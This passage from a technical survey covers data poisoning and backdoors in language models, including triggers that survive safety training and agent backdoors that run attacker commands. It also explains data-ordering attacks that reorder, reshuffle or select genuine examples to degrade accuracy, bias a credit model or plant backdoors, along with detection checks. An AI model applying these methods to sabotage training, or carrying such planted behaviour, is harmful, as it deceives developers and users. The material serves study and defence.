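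They conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the training data offers more places to plant a document while the number needed stays about the same. That seems right, but the documents still have to reach the training set, and some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues found that this step removed the effect of gibberish-style poison but let through about two-thirds of planted factual claims and opinions. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to gibberish-style poison, the kind that rewriting removes best.

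### Fine-tuning, and poison spread unevenly

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training on selected examples. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Teaching that model to switch from English to German took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

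The number of poisoned examples needed rises slightly with the size of the dataset, which is why the paper's title has "near-constant" rather than "constant". On the curves that the researchers fitted to these fine-tuning results, a hundredfold increase in the dataset adds about three to five examples. They warn that other curves would fit about as well. The training settings matter much more than the size of the dataset. In one test, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

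Souly and colleagues tested whether the placement of the poison mattered using Pythia, an open language model whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They poisoned every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and the poison made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each affected batch.

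The gaps between poisoned batches had little effect. Crowding did have one: when more poison went into each batch, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The researchers suspect that learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates, so an attacker who packs many examples into one update wastes some of them. (The simplified model doesn't predict this, since in that model only the total matters.)

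They also poisoned Pythia about a quarter of the way through its training, halfway through and almost at the end. In each case, four consecutive batches made up entirely of poison were enough. Four of Pythia's batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than the 250 that sufficed for one simple behaviour with the poison thinly spread, so 250 is not a universal constant.

In fine-tuning, the placement of the poisoned examples mattered more. They worked best when evenly mixed with the clean data. When they all came first, the clean examples that followed mostly wiped out their effect. When they came last, 100 poisoned examples were effective at a constant learning rate but failed if the rate shrank towards zero over the run, as it does in many training schedules. Somebody who controls the order of the data could therefore make the same poison stronger or weaker.

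### What later training does to a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining matters only if it survives the extensive further training a model goes through before anyone uses it. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the backdoor faded slowly. The rate depended on how they had planted it, but they compared only three methods and draw no conclusion about why. Just after the poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German after phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training corrected these mistakes faster than it removed the response to the real trigger. This helped the attacker, because the remaining backdoor, though weaker, was harder to find by accident.

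Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoors more. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the German-switching models to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and Pythia's fell almost to zero. This test favoured the defender because the training targeted the behaviour the researchers had planted, which a real developer would have to guess. Souly and colleagues say they did not test backdoors against realistic safety training.

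Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned models through two standard stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates good answers, and in direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to favour the better of two answers. The gibberish backdoor survived both stages, and so did one that made the model repeat its private instructions. A backdoor meant to switch off the model's refusals did not measurably survive. Souly and colleagues contrast this with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors could survive safety training, particularly in larger models. But Hubinger's team planted its backdoors directly by fine-tuning, which an outsider posting on the web can't do.

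The 2026 studies also disagree. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean DPO deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues started with backdoored coding models that responded to the trigger every time. Clean fine-tuning cut the response rate to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, then barely changed that rate.

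Reinforcement learning can even strengthen a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that it could raise a backdoor's success rate from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those used in training, because the planted behaviour earned higher rewards. The backdoor didn't strengthen when the original poisoning was weaker.

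Most of these results fit a simple explanation. Later training removes a planted behaviour when it teaches the opposite, tends to leave the behaviour alone when it never comes up, and strengthens the behaviour when it rewards it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies differ in so many other ways that it is only plausible. If it is right, a developer can't assume that safety training will remove a backdoor whose behaviour never comes up in that training.

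### More harmful behaviours

Gibberish is about the easiest thing to teach a language model, because producing it takes no skill or judgement about the situation, and it is more a nuisance than a danger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the 250-document result makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't by itself prove that so few documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. The largest model in the experiment was also far smaller than frontier models.

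Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, have come closest to testing a dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The trigger was meant to make an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. When the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to insert, it did so on 10.5%.

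So a pretraining backdoor can do serious harm and can survive a full, if small-scale, training process. But this one took about 500,000 documents, a share of 0.1%, which is far more than the 250 that Souly and colleagues used. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts. That figure is very noisy, since it comes from a single training run and a run with 20 times as much poison did slightly worse. Even 1.4% may be enough for an attacker with many chances.

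Hu and colleagues trained three models of different sizes on the same amount of text, so their experiments don't show whether the number of poisoned documents needed for a harmful behaviour stays constant as datasets grow.

They did find that the backdoor worked better in larger models. With the naturally occurring trigger, its success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. But Graf and colleagues found that planted brand preferences faded more in their larger models, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear pattern for most of their attacks. These studies planted different behaviours, and none used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so they provide little basis for predicting what would happen in a model of commercial size.

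Hu and colleagues expect large models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but say they couldn't afford to check. They also planted only a fixed command. It remains an open question whether poisoned web pages could teach a model to adapt its sabotage to the situation, for instance by putting a different flaw into each program it writes.

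## Data ordering attacks: changing the sequence of unaltered examples

A data ordering attacker uses only the developer's own examples, whereas the poisoners and backdoor attackers described so far all had to get their own material into the training data.

### Why the order matters

Start with two batches, and write $g_1$ and $g_2$ for their gradients at the starting parameters $\theta_1$. If batch 1 goes first, SGD takes the step $-\eta g_1$ and then computes the gradient of batch 2 from the new position. That gradient is no longer exactly $g_2$, because the loss is curved and its slopes change as the parameters move. The rates at which they change form a grid of numbers called the Hessian, written $H_2$ for batch 2. After a small step the new gradient is about $g_2-\eta H_2g_1$, so the two steps together lead to

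$$\theta_3\approx\theta_1-\eta\,(g_1+g_2)+\eta^2H_2\,g_1$$

If batch 2 goes first, the last term becomes $\eta^2H_1g_2$ and everything else stays the same.

Shumailov and colleagues build their attack on the same expansion for a whole epoch of $N$ batches, which they take from Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*:

$$\theta_{N+1}\approx\theta_1-\eta\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_N)+\eta^2\sum_{k<j}H_j\,g_k$$

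The part in brackets is the sum of every batch's gradient at the starting point, which is the same in any order. For every pair of batches, the last term multiplies the Hessian of the later batch $j$ by the gradient of the earlier batch $k$ and adds up the results, so it depends on the order. The formula leaves out an error that grows with the cube of $N\eta$.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. Batch A's loss is $(\theta-1)^2/2$, which is lowest at $\theta=1$. Batch B's loss is $2(\theta+1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta=-1$. Their gradients are $\theta-1$ and $4(\theta+1)$, which start at −1 and 4, and their curvatures are 1 and 4.

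With A first, the parameter moves from 0 to 0.1. B's gradient there is 4.4, so the second step takes the parameter to 0.1 − 0.44 = −0.34. With B first, the parameter moves to −0.4, where A's gradient is −1.4, and then to −0.4 + 0.14 = −0.26. The formula gives the same two answers:

$$\text{A first: }\;0-0.1\,(-1+4)+0.01\times4\times(-1)=-0.34$$
$$\text{B first: }\;0-0.1\,(4-1)+0.01\times1\times4=-0.26$$

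It is exact here because these losses have constant curvature and there are only two steps. The combined loss is lowest at −0.6, so training made more progress with A first. The last batch also had more influence, as the parameter finished closer to −1 when B was last and closer to 1 when A was last.

A gap of 0.08 is small, but an epoch of 1,560 batches contains about 1.2 million pairs of batches. With a random shuffle, their combined effect depends on chance. Its average over all possible orders isn't zero, and Smith and colleagues argue that this average effect helps explain why models trained with SGD do well on new data. An attacker tries to order the batches so that the combined effect is harmful.

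The formula shows why order matters, but it can't be used to predict how much. It assumes that $N\eta$ is small, which Smith and colleagues call "an extreme approximation". With 1,560 batches and a learning rate of 0.1, $N\eta$ is 156. The main CIFAR-10 experiments also used Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them.

In some conditions, the order of training examples can greatly affect what a network learns. In *The Order Is The Message*, the independent researcher LeDoux (2026) trained a small network on arithmetic with remainders after division by 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible problems. With ordinary shuffling, the network got 0.30% of test problems right after 5,000 epochs. It reached 99.5% in under 700 epochs with either of two orders that were repeated every epoch. Another order, designed to hinder learning,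 prevented it entirely.

LeDoux explains this with the same second-order term. Under random shuffling, its contributions point in different directions, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps, but under a consistent order they can line up, and the total then grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the second total would be 100 times as large as the first. Effects this large are unlikely to be typical, because arithmetic has a regular structure that a sequence of examples can follow, and photographs mostly don't.

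### Reordering, reshuffling and replacement

Suppose the training data consists of six examples in three batches: *ab*, *cd* and *ef*. An attacker can interfere in three ways:

- **Batch reordering** moves whole batches, for example to *ef*, *ab*, *cd*.
- **Batch reshuffling** moves examples between batches, for example to *ae*, *bd*, *cf*.
- **Batch replacement** repeats or leaves out examples, for example *ab*, *ab*, *ef*.

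Reordering and reshuffling use every example exactly once per epoch. Replacement repeats or omits some examples, which gives the attacker more freedom. Shumailov and colleagues used it to plant backdoors.

Reshuffling changes which examples' gradients are averaged together. The description of it as changing the order of data points inside batches is easy to misread. Swapping two examples within the same batch has no effect, because the update uses the average of their gradients, which doesn't depend on order.

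Moving single examples between batches is a much stronger attack than reordering whole batches. In a random shuffle, each batch of 32 mixes easy and hard examples, so its average loss varies only about 18% as much as the loss of a single example (one divided by the square root of 32). An attacker who can only reorder batches is therefore rearranging sets that differ little, while one who can move single examples can put the 32 hardest in one batch and the 32 easiest in another.

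Shumailov and colleagues have a theorem along these lines for a model with one parameter. Suppose the batch gradients follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the curvatures all lie between $m$ and $M$. Sorting the batches from the highest gradient to the lowest is certain to increase the expected size of the order-dependent term if

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\pi}\left(\frac{M}{m}-1\right)$$

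If the largest curvature is 1.5 times the smallest, for instance, $\sigma$ has to be at least 0.89 times $\mu$. Mixing examples into random batches of 32 leaves $\mu$ unchanged but makes $\sigma$ almost six times smaller, so the condition becomes much harder to meet. A larger order-dependent term doesn't always mean a worse model, though, so the theorem doesn't show how much an attack will reduce accuracy.

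Data order can disrupt SGD even when the model is just a straight line. The researchers fitted a line to noisy points around $y=2x+17$, using one point per batch and feeding in the points in order of their error. The line's two parameters swung around the right values and never settled. A learning rate ten times higher made the swings larger, while putting four points in each batch let the parameters settle.

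### How a black-box attacker picks a bad order

During the first epoch, the attacker passes every batch along untouched, keeps a copy, and trains a surrogate model on the same batches.

The attack begins in the second epoch. The attacker runs the surrogate on all the data they have stored to compute its losses. In a reordering attack, they sort whole batches by loss. In a reshuffling attack, they sort single examples by loss and divide the sorted list into new batches. Each time the training program requests a batch, the attacker replaces the one from the original shuffle with one of their own. They also train the surrogate on the substituted batch so that its losses keep tracking the target model's.

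In principle, the attacker should calculate the order-dependent term and look for the sequence that makes it most harmful. That would take a great deal of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues use the loss as a substitute, which takes much less. Examples the model gets badly wrong usually have large gradients, while those it gets right have gradients near zero. The researchers acknowledge that this may not hold for every model.

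They tried four ways of turning the ranking into a sequence. The table shows how each orders eight items, where 1 has the lowest loss and 8 the highest.

| Policy | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Low to high | 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 |
| High to low | 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1 |
| Oscillation inward | 8 1 7 2 6 3 5 4 |
| Oscillation outward | 5 4 6 3 7 2 8 1 |

Ordering examples from low to high difficulty resembles curriculum learning, in which developers start with easy examples to help the model learn. The attacker, however, sorts the whole epoch, so in a reshuffling attack each batch contains only examples of about the same difficulty.

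White-box attackers did about as well as black-box ones in reshuffling attacks. When the researchers varied the learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, the attacks generally worked as long as the surrogate model was learning, had a high enough learning rate and didn't finish learning straight away.

### What the attacks did to accuracy

Shumailov and colleagues tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection of small images in 100 classes) and on AGNews, a set of news articles that the model sorts by topic. They ran a replay version, in which the attacker kept feeding back the data recorded in the first epoch, and a fresh version, in which the attacker collected new batches from the pipeline in every epoch and rearranged those. The table gives test accuracy in percent for batches of 32, with the range across the four policies.

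| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AGNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, replay | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, fresh | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling, replay | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Reshuffling, fresh | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

The CIFAR-10 figures of 26% to 31% understate what reshuffling did. For each run, the researchers report the epoch with the best test loss, and for these runs that was the first one, when the attacker was still only watching. In almost all later epochs the model did little better than guessing, which on CIFAR-10 means about 10%. (They describe the CIFAR-100 replay runs in the same way, but list training accuracies of 96% or more for them, which is hard to believe after a single epoch.)

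The reordering result is weaker than it looks. The well-known drop in accuracy from 90.5% to about 79% comes from the replay version of the attack. With fresh data, reordering lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on CIFAR-100. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers say that test accuracy on the image tasks varies with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points, so most of those losses could be chance.

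Developers usually crop and rotate each training picture at random, differently in every epoch, so that the model can't simply memorise it. An attacker who replays the first epoch also repeats its crops and rotations, so the model sees identical pictures a hundred times. On CIFAR-10, training accuracy under replayed reordering rose from 95.5% to over 99% while test accuracy fell, as it would if the model were memorising. Reordering had almost no effect in either version on AGNews, which has no pictures to crop.

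Replaying the recorded batches in a random order would test whether the order matters. If accuracy still fell to 79%, the order would not be the cause. Shumailov and colleagues report no such run, so their results don't show how much of the 11 or 12 point drop is due to the order. An attacker inside the pipeline can cause the drop in accuracy either way. But reordering would probably reduce accuracy very little if the developer's software applies the random crops after the point where the attacker intervenes.

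Reshuffling doesn't have this problem, because it also did severe damage with fresh data. On CIFAR-10, two of the four policies kept the model's best accuracy below 11%. On AGNews, a text task, three of the policies lowered accuracy by 25 to 41 points, while oscillation inward lowered it by less than 3. The AGNews results vary much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of up to 15 points, so the ranking of the policies on that task means little.

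An attacker may prefer to slow training rather than stop the model from learning, because a slowdown is harder to recognise as sabotage. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, the researchers attacked only the tenth of 100 epochs and left the rest in random order. After low-to-high reordering, the model was still about 3 points behind at epoch 100. Batches that each contained a single class, such as 32 pictures of ships, caused the worst disruption. They undid much of what the model had learned, and the effect lasted for more than 90 epochs. The developer would pay for a full training run and get a slightly worse model, and nothing in the last 90 epochs would explain why.

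### Ordering a hundred examples

In September 2026, Li, Qiu and colleagues at the University of Toronto tried a much smaller intervention. In *Let the Neurons Die*, they rearranged 100 of the 60,000 handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard beginner's dataset. They targeted a known weakness of ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron that outputs zero when its input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every example passes back no gradient, so it may stop learning permanently.

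Their white-box attacker also knows the training data. The attacker builds the opening sequence one example at a time from a pool of 5,000. For each position, they try adding each unused example to the sequence, retrain the model on it from the same starting point, and keep the example that gives the lowest sum of weights in the chosen layer. Low weights tend to make the inputs to the ReLU units negative. Filling 100 positions exactly this way takes about 495,000 short training runs, which is practical only because the model is tiny.

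After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for ordinary training. Shorter sequences of 20, 50 and 75 examples gave 95.39%, 95.67% and 95.27%. The 50-example sequence reduced accuracy less than the 20-example one, which suggests that chance accounts for part of these differences. Li and colleagues ran each condition once, with the same random seed, and do not claim statistical significance. Even with ordinary training, accuracy fell by a tenth of a percentage point between the second and third epochs.

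The same team got much larger drops in accuracy from data poisoning. They generated synthetic images, labelled them all as the same digit and added 200 of them to the training set, which the developer then shuffled without manipulation. In most of their tests, accuracy after five epochs was about 86% to 88%. Some models recovered within the five epochs, including those trained on 2,000 synthetic images spread over all ten digits. This attack added new images, so the result isn't evidence about reordering unaltered examples, although one of the two methods used a model trained on badly ordered data to design the images.

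An attacker who can add 200 images therefore seems to have little reason to reorder 100 genuine ones, at least on MNIST. Reordering makes more sense for an attacker who can't change the data, or who expects the developer to check it.

One such attacker is a participant in federated learning, where many people or companies each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send back the updates. Participants run their own training, so they can change the order of the data without breaking into anything. *BadSampler* (2024) describes an attack in which dishonest participants train on clean local data in an order that makes the shared model forget what it has learned. They choose the examples according to the model's current errors, so the attack depends partly on which examples are used, not only on their order.

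There is much less evidence about large language models. Souly and colleagues studied order in fine-tuning, but their results concern poisoned examples, not clean ones. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic features, using the Pythia models. The order affected how stably the smaller models trained, and the differences narrowed in larger ones. None of those orders was meant to do harm, so a hostile order might still work on a large model.

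### A sexist model from representative data

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge and one of Shumailov's co-authors, described a subtler use of ordering on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper. A company or a country might want a credit-scoring model that is secretly sexist, while still being able to claim that it trained the model fairly. It could collect financial data that represents the whole population, but start the training on ten rich men and ten poor women from that data. These early examples would skew the model, an effect Anderson calls "initialisation bias". An auditor who examined only the dataset would find nothing wrong with it.

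This was a thought experiment, and the paper itself leaves fairness to future work. Two years later, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, tested something close to it. They trained small networks on US survey data to predict whether a person earns $50,000 or more, and measured how differently the networks treated men and women. Their main measure, average odds, is

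$$\text{AO}=\frac{\Delta\text{TPR}+\Delta\text{FPR}}{2}$$

Here $\Delta\text{TPR}$ is the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identifies, and $\Delta\text{FPR}$ is the gap in the share of low earners it wrongly labels as high earners. If the model identifies 80% of high-earning men and 70% of high-earning women, and mislabels 10% of low-earning men and 6% of low-earning women, the score is (10 + 4)/2, or 7 points. A score of zero means equal treatment by this measure.

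Ganesh and colleagues first asked why this score varies so much between training runs that are supposed to be identical. They trained 50 networks with different starting parameters but the same data order, and the scores rose and fell almost in step from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they kept the starting parameters the same and varied the order, the correlation was 0.04. The order was therefore responsible for nearly all of the variation. (Anderson's "initialisation bias" refers to the first examples, not to the starting parameters.)

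High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the model's predictions for them were the least stable. The share of them whose prediction changed during late training was almost twice that of any other group. Overall performance stayed fairly steady, so a developer who watched only that would have seen little of this instability.

The researchers then chose the order deliberately, giving 50 fully trained networks one more epoch on the same data. They filled the end of the epoch with batches that contained three low-earning women for every high-earning one and moved the leftover examples to the beginning, so every example still appeared once. This made the networks less fair to women while keeping their overall accuracy, and two standard methods for reducing bias failed to cancel the effect. When the final batches instead contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women,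 networks trained without the usual bias corrections became about as fair as those trained with them.

Anderson was right that representative data can produce an unfair model if somebody controls the order, but the experiments suggest that skewed examples have more effect at the end of training than at the start. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks with different histories and trained them all on the same sequence of batches, and their fairness scores converged regardless of those histories. In that setting, twenty people at the start would make up about 0.015% of the first epoch, with hundreds of epochs still to come. In the two-batch example, too, each epoch shrinks any difference in the starting position to 54% of its size, so only 0.2% of it is left after ten epochs.

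A biased order at the start of training might still work in other settings. Ganesh and colleagues tested biased orders only on small networks that had already finished training. Shumailov and colleagues attacked a larger network in its tenth epoch, and the attack still had an effect 90 epochs later, so larger networks don't always recover from early interference. But a dishonest lender who wanted to be sure of the result would do better to save the ten rich men and ten poor women, and many more like them, for the last epoch.

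Later work on speech recognition found that even shuffles made without an attacker can produce very different levels of fairness. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech model on 460 hours of recordings with six different random seeds. All the runs began from the same parameters, so the seed could affect little besides the data order and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on recordings similar to the training data, but the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points on a separate set.

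In a balanced comparison using three of the seeds, the choice of seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups, and how heavily the model compressed the audio accounted for 8.3%. For gender and age, compression mattered far more than the seed. Most of the variation between seeds remained when the researchers turned dropout off, which suggests that it came from the data order. Ginjala and colleagues don't call data order the only cause, because they hadn't ruled out small differences in the graphics processors' arithmetic. With 960 hours of more varied recordings, the seed mattered much less.

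Nobody was attacking that model, but the result suggests an attack that needs no code to rearrange batches during training. The attacker could train the model with many seeds, pick the seed whose result they like best, and get the developer to use that seed. In the comments on the blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), one reader objected that anyone who can reorder the data can surely change it too. Another replied with a similar idea, an imaginary code contribution that adds one line to fix the random seed and is described as "make training more reproducible".

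That is normally good practice, and a reviewer would have little reason to refuse it. Some software makes the change unnecessary. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) studied how machine-learning software generates random numbers and found seeds that came from a fixed piece of text or the computer's clock, which an attacker may be able to guess. Choosing a seed gives the attacker far less control than choosing the order directly, because they can pick only from orders that the shuffle produces. They would also need a training run for every seed they try, and the attack works only if the developer's run follows theirs closely.

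## Backdoors planted by selecting unaltered examples

The data ordering attacks described so far make a model less accurate, slower to train or less fair. Shumailov and colleagues also used genuine examples to make a model give particular wrong answers. They call the method batch-order poisoning when it targets a single input and batch-order backdooring when it plants a backdoor. In both, the attacker feeds the model correctly labelled, unaltered examples that change its parameters in roughly the way a poisoned batch would.

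### Imitating a poisoned update

SGD uses only the average of a batch's gradients, and different batches can have similar averages. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a poisoned batch would have the gradient (2, −1). The attacker finds two genuine examples with gradients (5, 1) and (−1, −3). Neither resembles the poison, but their average is (2, −1), so training on the pair moves the parameters exactly as the poisoned batch would.

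To plant a backdoor, the attacker first builds a poisoned batch by adding the trigger to some training images and labelling them with the class they want. This batch never reaches the model. The attacker only computes its gradient at the current parameters, $g^\dagger$, using the target model itself (white-box) or a surrogate (black-box). They then compare it with the gradients $g_b$ of batches $b$ drawn from the genuine dataset, and look for the batch that solves

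$$\min_{b}\;\big\|g^\dagger-g_b\big\|^2$$

The attackers search for the genuine batch whose gradient is closest to the poisoned batch's gradient, measured by the sum of squared differences over all the parameters. They pass that batch to the training program, then search again for the next attack batch because the parameters have changed.

Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching has a similar aim, but its attacker alters pixels until the gradients match, whereas here the attacker can only choose among existing examples. There are about $10^{115}$ ways to pick 32 images from CIFAR-10's 50,000, too many to check, so Shumailov and colleagues drew 300 batches at random and kept the one whose gradient was closest to the poisoned one. They also used ordinary examples for up to 30% of each attack batch, because a larger hand-picked share imitates the poison better but conflicts more with normal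 learning.

### How close the match can be

For a model with one parameter, the researchers estimate how many random batches an attacker has to try. If batch gradients follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the attacker wants a probability of $1-p$ of landing within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the target gradient $g^\dagger$, the number is about

$$n\approx\frac{\ln p}{\ln\!\left[1-\frac{2\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{g^\dagger-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]}$$

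where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve. For a 95% chance of getting within a tenth of a standard deviation, the attacker needs 36 batches if the target is an average gradient, about 280 if it is two standard deviations from the average, and about 3,400 if it is three. So 300 tries would be a reasonable number for a one-parameter model.

A real network has millions of parameters, and a single batch has to match all of them. With just ten independent parameters and an 8% chance of matching each, only one batch in 93 billion would match all ten. The paper's formula for many parameters overestimates the chance of success because it requires only that some batch come close on each parameter, not that the same batch come close on all of them. Some targets are also impossible to match. If the second number in every genuine gradient is twice the first, no batch can come close to (1,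 1). The method therefore works only if genuine gradients vary in every direction.

Work on a related problem, called forging, also suggests that close matches are hard to find. A forger who wants to claim falsely that a model learned from different data needs a second batch that produces the same update. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that such batches exist when updates are averages. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) gives a method that matches a batch of 32 handwritten digits almost perfectly, but the method changes the pixels and doesn't guarantee valid images. An attacker who can't change any pixels has far fewer possible batches to choose from.

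Three hundred random batches therefore can't contain a close match when the network is large, so the attack must use a rough one. Shumailov and colleagues say the network learns the poison over a few batches even when individual matches are poor. Presumably the errors point in different directions and partly cancel, while the parts that resemble the poison add up.

### Results on small models

The researchers first tried to change the label a network gave to one randomly chosen input. They trained four kinds of network on clean data for ten epochs and then inserted 95 attack batches. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 gave the attacker's label after three to five of these batches, MobileNet after about ten and VGG-16 after about 50. The networks lost up to 10% of their accuracy, which a developer might well notice.

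The backdoor experiments used VGG16 on CIFAR-10. During ten epochs of training, the attacker inserted up to 20 attack batches for every 50,000 ordinary examples, then added a final run of attack batches. The paper gives the length of that run as 10, 80 or 90 batches in different places, but reports that three to five were usually enough. One trigger was a flag-like pattern across the whole picture, and the other was nine white lines at the top.

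The table shows trigger accuracy, the percentage of triggered test images that the network assigned the attacker's label. Random guessing would score about 10%, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

| | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10.9 ± 1.5 | 9.8 ± 1.3 | 10.0 ± 2.3 |
| Altered images and labels | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.7 ± 0.4 |
| Flag, white-box | 91.0 ± 13.0 | 77.1 ± 17.0 | 69.5 ± 20.7 |
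| Flag, black-box | 56.3 ± 19.6 | 48.8 ± 23.3 | 68.1 ± 18.6 |
| Nine lines, white-box | 33.9 ± 7.4 | 25.0 ± 3.8 | 21.8 ± 4.5 |
| Nine lines, black-box | 17.6 ± 3.7 | 16.6 ± 4.8 | 16.2 ± 4.0 |

The paper's headline figures are 91% ± 13 for a white-box attacker and 68% ± 19 for a black-box one. These are the best results for each, and they come from different batch sizes. With batches of 32, the white-box attacker reached 91% and the black-box attacker only 56%.

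The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations across target classes, the labels that the attacker wanted the trigger to produce. The attack worked much better for some labels than for others. Results with an average of 91% and a standard deviation of 13 can't be spread evenly around the average, because none can exceed 100%. Nine classes at 95% and one at 52% would give about those figures. Some of the variation may also come from the networks' different starting parameters. An attacker who needs one particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit, can't rely on the average.

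A black-box attacker also often made the network mislabel images without controlling which wrong label it gave. With the flag trigger and batches of 32, the network mislabelled 79% of triggered images but gave the attacker's chosen label to only 56%, so at least 22% got some other wrong label.

The backdoor was hard to notice from accuracy on clean images. The white-box flag attack left test accuracy at 78.5%, compared with 79.6% for ordinary training. An attack that altered the data lowered it to 73.3%.

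The triggers were much more conspicuous. Both affected 30% of the picture, whereas Gu and colleagues needed only one pixel in their digit experiments. Shumailov and colleagues say their method controls the network's decisions on inputs far from anything in the training data. If so, it may need a conspicuous trigger, though the nine-line trigger shows that even this isn't always enough.

The attacks had some success with text too. In a small text classifier, the trigger was a string of 50 commas. With batches of 32, the white-box attack reached 69% trigger accuracy and the black-box attack reached 58%, compared with 16% without an attack. With batches of 128, trigger accuracy fell to 5% and 3%. Larger batches should make the search harder, since averaging over more examples makes unusual gradients rarer. That fits most of the results, though not the black-box flag attack, which did best with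 batches of 128.

### Repeated examples and what a count would catch

The backdoors rely on batch replacement, in which examples can repeat or go missing, and the section that reports them is titled "Backdoors with batch replacement". The abstract is therefore misleading when it describes all these attacks as changing only the order of the data. The paper doesn't show that pure reordering or reshuffling can plant a backdoor.

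This matters for detection because a developer can count how often each example enters an update. In an epoch without an attack, every count is one. Twenty attack batches of 32 use 640 examples. If these batches are added to the ordinary ones, most of those 640 examples will have a count of two. If they replace ordinary batches, other examples will have a count of zero. The developer has to count after the point where the attacker interferes, or the count will include ordinary batches that the attacker later discarded.

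A more careful attacker might pass this test. They could choose 20 attack batches that share no examples and supply the other 49,360 examples at random as usual, so that each example is still used once. The search for attack batches only samples at random, so it would still have plenty of choice if limited to unused examples. Ganesh and colleagues arranged their unfair batches in much this way. Shumailov and colleagues don't report trying it for a backdoor. Counting how often each example is used would have caught the attack they ran, but might not catch every version.

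Comparing the actual batches with the expected ones would be a stricter check. New software makes this more practical. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader that produces identical batches regardless of the number of processors, as long as the data preparation settings stay the same.

### From VGG16 to large language models

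The black-box reordering attack needs a first epoch to record the data, but *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) notes that current language models train for a limited number of epochs. If training uses most of the data only once, the attacker finishes recording it just as training ends. An attacker who can read the stored data beforehand, or who knows that the developer is using a public dataset, doesn't need that first epoch. An attacker inside the training pipeline could also hold back some examples and choose from them. Nobody appears to have tested either approach on a large language model.

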